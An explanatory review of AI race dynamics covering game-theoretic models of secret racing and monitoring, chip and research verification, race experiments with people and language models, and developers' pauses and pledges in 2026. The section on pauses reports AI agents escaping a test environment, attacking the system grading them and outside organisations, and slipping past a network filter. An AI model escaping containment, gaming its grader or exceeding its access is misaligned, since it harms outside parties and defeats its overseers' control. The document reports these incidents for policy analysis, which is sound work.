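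In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, companies can respond to each other, and the threat of a race keeps them from breaking away. To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suppose each new model stays inside the company for a fixed time, L, before release. Rivals learn about the model only when the company releases it, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create danger.

Suppose both companies are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing for a time L before it finds out and starts racing too. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress. It keeps that lead because both companies now move at the same speed.

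The critical delay, L\*, is the delay in discovering cheating at which racing unseen is worth as much as pacing. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs described earlier, pacing is an equilibrium only if rivals discover cheating within L\*. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium, however quickly rivals discover cheating. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium however long discovery takes, because racing is no better than pacing even in secret.

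The earlier example had α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With these values and a constant hazard λ, the value of racing unseen is

1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

Pacing is worth 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival responds immediately, 0.382 if it takes 0.3 units of time to find out, and 0.410 if it takes a whole unit. Pacing and cheating are worth the same at a delay of about 0.61. The table repeats the calculation for other hazards. Its figures follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formula but don't appear in their paper.

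| Constant hazard | Longest delay at which pacing holds (L\*) |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1 or more** | No limit |

When the danger is lower, developers need to detect cheating sooner. A cheater risks less at a hazard of 0.7 than at 0.9, so a smaller lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile. This makes an agreement harder to design, because developers that see only a moderate danger need the closest monitoring and are probably the least willing to accept it.

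The time units don't correspond to any particular number of months. Companies in the example are extremely impatient, since a payoff loses 95% of its value if it arrives one unit later. The paper's model may make secret racing look too attractive, because in it a hidden AI system can't cause a catastrophe until it is released. In reality, an unreleased system can escape from a test, which would put the cheating company in danger sooner.

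The two findings about information are compatible. Armstrong and colleagues consider what happens when developers know how strong their rivals are, in a race where nobody can respond. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens when developers can see whether a rival has sped up and punish it for doing so. An inspector who reported only that a developer had stayed within its limit would show rivals that it had not sped up, but would reveal little about its strength. In practice, close monitoring would probably reveal both. If the agreement then collapsed, rivals that knew they were almost level would be in the dangerous situation that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

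### When faster news makes things worse

Better monitoring can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. This can happen in the model from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where each company suspects that its rival will never stop. Quick detection helps a company that stops first, because a rational rival will soon follow. But a company also loses less by waiting, since it will soon know whether its rival has stopped.

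In one of their examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The results depend on how long news of a stop takes to arrive on average:

- **More than 2.3 units of time:** An agreement to stop at the same moment can hold, because waiting for proof is too dangerous.
- **Between 0.56 and 2.3 units:** Each company would rather wait for proof, so neither stops and the race ends in catastrophe.
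- **Less than 0.56 units:** Stopping first is worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow quickly enough.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that would have survived with either worse or much better monitoring. This is less of a concern when trust is high, because each company is willing to stop first even if it learns of its rivals' progress more slowly.

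### How much time there is to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a country that secretly broke a pause agreement would take to catch up with the leader. In its scenario, two countries agree to pause when one is six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would get 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader and 19% from its own research. Less knowledge is left to copy as the gap closes, so a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, rather than six.

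That time shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After two years, the same secret project would take only 5.7 months. The leader has less time to discover the project and restart its own, so it has to monitor the follower more closely to deter cheating. Gan calculates that once the project would take less than about 6.9 months, adequate monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one country.

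| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| **Main example** | 18.9 months |
| **Both countries do equal safety research and can verify it** | 25.5 months |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 months |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It can't start |

The pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would last five years, longer than any of these. Gan's dates show that an inspection system good enough for the first year may be too slow for the third, but they depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they don't show that the plan would fail. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove the main cause of the problem in his model.

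Closely matched countries have even less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were level, an agreement would hold only if a cheater needed a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage.

### What outsiders can check

When Vice President Vance was asked whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his answer to explain why governments need ways to verify an agreement.

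Computing hardware is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors can count advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls as ways to enforce an agreement. Under such an agreement, developers would have to prove that they were following the rules if their computing exceeded a threshold, set either in total calculations or in calculations per second. The review covers only specialised AI chips, and leaves open whether a developer could get around the rules with ordinary processors or the graphics chips in home computers. It considers whether the methods are technically feasible, but not whether governments or companies would accept them.

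Counting chips doesn't show what a developer is doing with them. A data centre may be training a more powerful model, which a pause would forbid, or serving customers, which it might allow. A large training run uses a lot of electricity at a steady rate, so power use can reveal a big cluster of chips and roughly how much computing it is doing. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling. Software that classifies computing jobs can help, though it becomes less accurate when a developer spreads its training across several cloud companies.

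*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. That rate matters a great deal when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of secret training runs and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate projects. If one project in 100 is a secret run, only about 16% of the alarms will be real. A government that restarted its own programme after every alarm would usually be retaliating against a rival that had not cheated.

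Another approach is to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, but each side may suspect the other of tampering with the recording equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to do this without a processor that both sides trust. The method would provide raw evidence of how a developer used its chips, but inspectors would still need other methods to confirm that the developer had described the work correctly and followed the rules.

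Better algorithms are the hardest kind of progress to detect, because a researcher can have an important idea without buying any chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, because progress in one can make up for limits on another. He lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and espionage. Some are not ready to use, and he accepts that others may prove undesirable.

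Experiments that need a lot of computing power are easier to police because inspectors can look for the hardware. Small experiments leave fewer traces, so detecting them would depend more on whistleblowers, who may come forward within days or never. That makes it hard to promise that rivals will learn of cheating within a particular time.

### What an evaluator inside a company could report

The models a company sells are easy for rivals to test, but they may be well behind the ones its own staff are using. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the company could address this by reporting on models before their release. They give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

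METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how each company was using them. It also saw the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. An evaluator with this access could probably tell that a company had built a much stronger model months before customers saw it.

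METR designed the study to assess safety, not to tell competitors how fast anyone was moving. It gave each company a private report, and the companies then decided which private evidence METR could publish, though they had no control over its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, it omits nothing from any company that was important to those conclusions. That assurance helps readers judge how dangerous the models are, but a rival checking for cheating would need to know about a sudden jump in capability, which might not affect the report's conclusions.

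METR's assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and the public report appeared on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended. A competitor that relied on the report would have learned in May about models METR had examined in February or March. Rivals may have heard about the models earlier from former employees or later from a product launch, so the delay in this one source doesn't show how long the models stayed unknown to them. In Gan's scenario, a nine-week delay would use up almost a third of the 6.9 months a country needs to respond.

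In September 2026, Anthropic promised evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Evaluators in that position could report much sooner. But they would support pacing only if they measured progress as well as safety, and if they could warn rivals without the company's permission, which a cheating company would have good reason to refuse. If the evaluators reported on a fixed schedule, rivals could treat a missing report as a warning.

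### Secrets and laggards

A developer that allows inspection may give away the methods that keep it ahead. A state also risks showing an enemy what to attack, and Coe and Vaynman consider this risk the main obstacle to arms control. Gan's monitoring costs cover the resources that monitoring uses but not this loss of security. Countries with a lot to hide would therefore find a pause harder to sustain than his dates suggest.

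Leaks would also help laggards catch up, which could make the agreement less stable. In Gan's scenario, knowledge spreading from the leader closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If inspectors passed on more of the leader's methods, the follower could secretly overtake the leader in less time, so the leader would have to monitor the follower more closely. A smaller lead would also be more dangerous if the agreement broke down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 0.5, a leader whose advantage fell from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut its precautions from 80% to 40%.

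This is a strong objection to making all research transparent, as the *AI 2040* plan would do during its pause. It is a weaker objection to using evaluators who see a great deal but report very little. For example, evaluators could tell rivals each week how much computing power a developer had used for training, without revealing how its models work. Rivals would learn whether the developer was exceeding its limit, but almost nothing that would help them catch up.

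Such a narrow report would not reveal a better algorithm. To detect one, evaluators would have to examine the research and judge whether it broke the agreement, and rivals would have to accept that judgement without seeing the evidence. Spies would also target the evaluators, who would know secrets from every competitor they inspected.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, so a developer with a large lead may gain by revealing it. A developer with a small lead has a reason to keep quiet, because a rival that knew the race was close would cut corners to win. But if leaders disclosed only large leads, rivals could take silence as a sign that the race was close.

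## How people and language models behave in race experiments

In most formal models of the race, developers work out their best choice and then make it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do by having them play an online game in which two companies compete for technological supremacy.

### The game

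In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each company also earns an income of 1 point if both choose Safe, or 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and players never know which round will be the last. The company that has taken the most steps wins 100 points. If the two companies tie, they split the prize.

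Only a company that wins or ties risks losing its prize and all its income because of unsafe choices. The risk is a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a company that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

Suppose each company chooses Safe or Unsafe once and keeps to it, and let p be the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, two Safe companies earn 9 points each and split the prize, for a total of 59 each. If an Unsafe company races a Safe one and wins, it collects 121.6 points, which it keeps with probability 1 − p, and the Safe company gets 5.4. Two Unsafe companies collect 68 each and keep them with the same probability.

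- **Both choosing Safe is an equilibrium** if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which means that p is at least about 0.515.
- **Both choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium** if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which means that p is at most about 0.921.

Below 0.515, mutual Unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium. Between the two limits both outcomes are equilibria, and above 0.921 only mutual Safe play is. The expected payoffs for the three risks in the experiment are as follows:

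| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The game in the first row is a deadlock, because both companies prefer both playing Unsafe to both playing Safe. The other two are stag hunts. By these payoffs, a company facing a maximum risk of 60% should choose Safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At a maximum risk of 90%, that threshold falls to 3%.

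A company that can change its choice between rounds can beat a rival that always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once and staying half a step ahead. In a nine-round race, that single choice carries only a 10% risk, even when the maximum risk is 90%. So when players can react to each other, it is never an equilibrium for both to always choose Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two versions of tit for tat, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the equilibria consist of the two strategies that start with Unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to use the tit for tat that starts with Safe.

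### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Of those in the main analysis, 44% were South African and 11% Polish. The prize of 100 points was worth £2.

| Maximum risk | Participants who finished | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 64.0% |
| **60%** | 104 | 55.8% |
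| **90%** | 139 | 56.4% |

The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. At 90%, players who stuck to one choice should have preferred Safe even with almost no trust in their rival, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. People took more risks in that version in a simple comparison of averages, but the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that accounted for paired players influencing each other.

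Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict how often they chose Unsafe either. The experiment measured this appetite before the race by asking each participant to choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 45% chance to about 66%. Part of this association may reflect differences between pairs. When the researchers allowed each pair its own underlying rate of Unsafe play, a comparable estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

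The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind leads people to take risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the most detailed regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses, so a new experiment would have to confirm the results.

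The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to take risks. An Unsafe choice always earns more in the round, and a player who loses the race never faces the risk they have built up. So a trailing player who chose Unsafe would face that risk only if they caught up.

### What language models did

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played both companies.

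Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk, as these rates of Unsafe choices over whole races show:

| Model | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
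| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to the maximum risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum of 10% and almost never at 90%.

People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human participants, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but for different reasons. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices and only 7% in one of GPT-5.4-nano's. Comparing only the averages would therefore wrongly suggest that GPT-5.4-nano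 is a good stand-in for people.

Instructions about risk affected the models' choices far more than risk appetite affected people's. When the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are better evidence of how closely a model follows its prompt than of any preference of its own.

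The models may not have understood the game well enough to play it strategically. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The larger models might have done better.

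Only the two OpenAI models played races with more than two companies:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| **Three** | 84% | 16% |
| **Four** | 87% | 27% |
| **Five** | 84% | 22% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the figures can't isolate the effect of competition. In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, with GPT-5-nano choosing Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal arises partly because a company that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead.

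### Near and distant supremacy

The experimental game grew out of a theoretical model in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, by Han, Pereira and two colleagues (2019). Developers in the model imitate those who are doing better rather than calculate their own best choice, so successful strategies spread through the population. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some play tit for tat, starting safe. The most important factor is how many rounds of development it takes to reach supremacy.

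If supremacy is near, the final prize outweighs any income along the way. Let s be the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, and p the chance that a developer who is always unsafe suffers a disaster. Finishing s times as fast makes the prize s times as valuable, because the model measures success per round.

1. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones get (1 − p)s/2 each. Safety is better for both if p is above 1 − 1/s.
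2. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)s, and the safe one gets nothing.
3. A developer equally likely to meet either type therefore gets 1/4 on average by being safe and 3(1 − p)s/4 by being unsafe. Safety spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers who imitate one another end up developing unsafely, even though all of them would be better off if they all developed safely. Tit for tat doesn't help, because a developer that is safe for even one round has already lost the race. More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers, the second threshold given by the formula is 94%.

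If supremacy is distant, the prize matters little compared with the income from ordinary products. A developer playing tit for tat loses a little in the first round and then matches its rival. With the paper's standard costs and benefits and no outside penalty for unsafe products, tit for tat wins out over unsafe development when the risk of disaster is above 25%. Unconditional safety wins out only when the risk is above 64%. In simulations with a 75% risk, unsafe developers made up 81% of the population when supremacy was near and between 13% and 20% when it was distant.

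Han and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is enough in a distant race even if monitoring is weak, and that announcing the imminent arrival of AGI could speed up the race. They use "monitoring" to mean catching unsafe developers and withdrawing their products. But a tit-for-tat player always knows what its rival did in the previous round, so the result doesn't show that reciprocity works when rivals can hide their progress.

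The 2026 experiment resembles a race in which supremacy is near, because the prize is worth several times the income from nine rounds. People still seem to have reciprocated, but not enough to make safety the norm.

### Forty-three simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the future of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is its facilitators' account of 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, played two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided their research effort. They could also negotiate, spy, sign treaties and keep some of their moves secret. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

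The facilitators give frequencies in words, not counts. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In most games, governments competed by backing their own companies, and in a large minority they took more direct control of those companies. Negotiations near the end usually failed to satisfy both governments, and players often broke agreements they had drafted in haste. Most games also involved deception. In one game, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty restricting research on new capabilities but secretly continued the research.

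Cooperation worked best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification. The facilitators came to think that a successful agreement had to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments. This guarantee would limit how much each could lose if the other got ahead.

These games are better evidence of how an agreement can fail than of how often one would. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and later wrote up their impressions, and only 17 of the 43 games had written records. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened, which partly explains how often companies raced.

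### What carries over to real developers

The tendency to respond to an opponent's last move is the finding most likely to apply outside the experiment, because people also reciprocate in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If developers do the same, one company's visible shortcuts or restraint could spread to its rivals. We can learn much less about developers from the rates of Unsafe play, since they depend on invented payoffs.

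The stakes were also tiny. Someone who gambles with a £2 prize may be more careful with a company or a country, but would also be more tempted to win. Participants couldn't talk to their opponents, whereas developers can explain their actions and make promises. The *Intelligence Rising* games suggest that talking is not enough if players can cheat in secret.

Opponents in the experiment were anonymous, so nobody had a reputation to protect. A real company that breaks a safety promise still has to face the same customers, investors and regulators afterwards. Each participant also decided alone, whereas a company relies on staff who may refuse to take part, resign or alert the public. The experiment had no courts or regulators that could punish recklessness.

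The most important difference is that the risk in the experiment was private. A company could lose everything through its own Unsafe choices but never through its rival's. Suppose instead that either company's failure ruined both, that the two risks were independent, and that the maximum risk was 60%. For companies with fixed choices, the equilibrium limits of 0.515 and 0.921 would stay the same. But choosing Unsafe when the rival did too would add to the danger, so a company would need to be only 46% sure that its rival would choose Safe, instead of 68%, to choose Safe itself.

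## What AI developers have done under competition

Since 2023, the leading developers have made many promises of restraint, kept some and rewritten others. Their conduct is a limited test of the four views, because there are only a few of these companies and much of the evidence comes from them.

### Promises before 2026

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and shares good practice. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members still decide for themselves what to build and when to release it.

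Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a plan stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep those risks within its limits. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own limits and could later revise its plan.

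Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version, 3.0, dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change fits the view that self-interest leads rivals to race. A rule of this kind also can't produce mutual restraint in a close race. Even if every developer followed it, none would have a significant lead, so none would pause, however great the danger. But two developers that each promised to pause if the other did could both pause.

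### The employees' letter

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow down AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of its rival OpenAI.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public letter can therefore reduce the doubt that keeps developers racing in a stag hunt. But signing required no sacrifice from the companies, and most signers don't decide how fast their employers develop AI.

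### Pauses after the break-ins

In the July 2026 test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environment and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. According to Holland & Knight, this was the first time a leading developer had verifiably lost control of its own model in a formal test.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and at the end of August the company said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

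OpenAI stopped again in September. It reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

| Restraint | What prompted it | What rivals did |
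|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic also paused some training, because of its own incidents |
| **Anthropic, August** | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | OpenAI's pause overlapped with it, for its own reasons |
| **OpenAI, September** | Its agents' further breaches | Anthropic and Google announced new models |
| **Anthropic, November to January** | No incident, according to the company | OpenAI proposed common limits on the day of the announcement |

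The two August pauses overlapped, but neither depended on the other. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the first pause did not keep it out of the market for long.

The September pause was a better opportunity for rivals to get ahead. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Both companies must have done most of the work before OpenAI stopped, so the launches don't show that they sped up to exploit the pause. They also give no sign that either company slowed down to match it.

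OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A developer in a stag hunt would have this worry, but so would a developer in a prisoner's dilemma who wanted a binding rule. OpenAI also had a reason to stress the competitive harm, since it was arguing for common standards.

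These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks despite competition, but they are poor evidence that it would stop because of a danger its own systems had not yet shown. A developer whose agents attack outsiders can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so it has selfish reasons to fix the problem whatever its rivals do. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

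### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

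He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His proposal had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
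- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic made only one promise unconditionally, and it was the one that would slow the company down least. The limits on speed were part of the other two steps, which need the cooperation of rivals or governments. Holland & Knight reports that these limits could cover training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

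A developer would behave this way if it saw some danger but expected to lose too much by slowing down alone. Critics such as Andreessen would also expect this behavior from a company seeking protection for its lead. The proposal alone is not enough evidence to tell which motive mattered more.

### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, backed the essay on the day it appeared. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Business Today.

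ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If he thought each company could manage the danger by itself, he would see less need for an agreement than Amodei did. Such differences in how developers perceive the danger make an agreement harder to reach. A pact among the other American developers would leave Meta free to catch up.

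The companies had begun discussing a more modest form of cooperation before Amodei's essay. In July, Hassabis had proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Such testing would affect speed only if a model that failed had to wait.

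Business Today reports that Altman told his staff such a body would have to form without the US government taking the lead. He had good reason to think so, because President Trump, in a series of social media posts, criticised restrictions on AI development and attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to slow it. Trump's opposition was a serious obstacle to Amodei's plan, because American companies that agreed on a pace of development without government help would risk more antitrust lawsuits like the one subscribers filed within a week of the essay.

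### A promise that rivals copied

The promise to admit evaluators is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer copying another's restraint. On 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman made the promise, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI systems:

- **Apollo Research** would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.
- **METR** would assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
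- **Transluce** would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** would analyse what happens inside models during training.

METR's assignment suggests that OpenAI had either resumed large-scale training or expected to do so soon.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives each organisation only the access that a particular evaluation needs, and calls the agreements a first phase. Apollo has a team of six working inside the company for four months. It can publish its findings, and OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.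 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had tried to set a minimum standard in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their pay not to depend on their findings. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements. OpenAI's choice of four evaluators fits the request for several organisations, but its power to withhold employees' statements is harder to reconcile with full editorial control.

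Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that none of the companies has fully provided the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. He thinks this is partly because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

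Amodei believes rivals copy good practices because they compete for staff. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top", though he admits a leading company also accelerates the field. His account is based on recruiting experience, not on a comparison with companies that did nothing similar.

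OpenAI's agreements only partly fit his theory. Altman made his promise before the government had asked for anything, which suggests that a rival influenced him. But when OpenAI announced the agreements, it linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A developer also gives up much less of its lead by accepting evaluators than by pausing, so the case can't show that rivals would copy a larger sacrifice.

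### What the White House Accord leaves out

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each company agreed to set up four layers of protection: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. For now, the Accord has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results.

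The signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. None of these dates concerns the speed of development.

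Gan therefore expects the Accord to leave the race almost unchanged. Each developer still chooses how much compute to use for capability research and gains as much as before by finishing early. Audits could lead developers to do more safety work, so he calculates what would happen if all three developers in his main scenario used more of their compute for safety.

| Compute spent on safety | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
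|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| **10%** | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| **25%** | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

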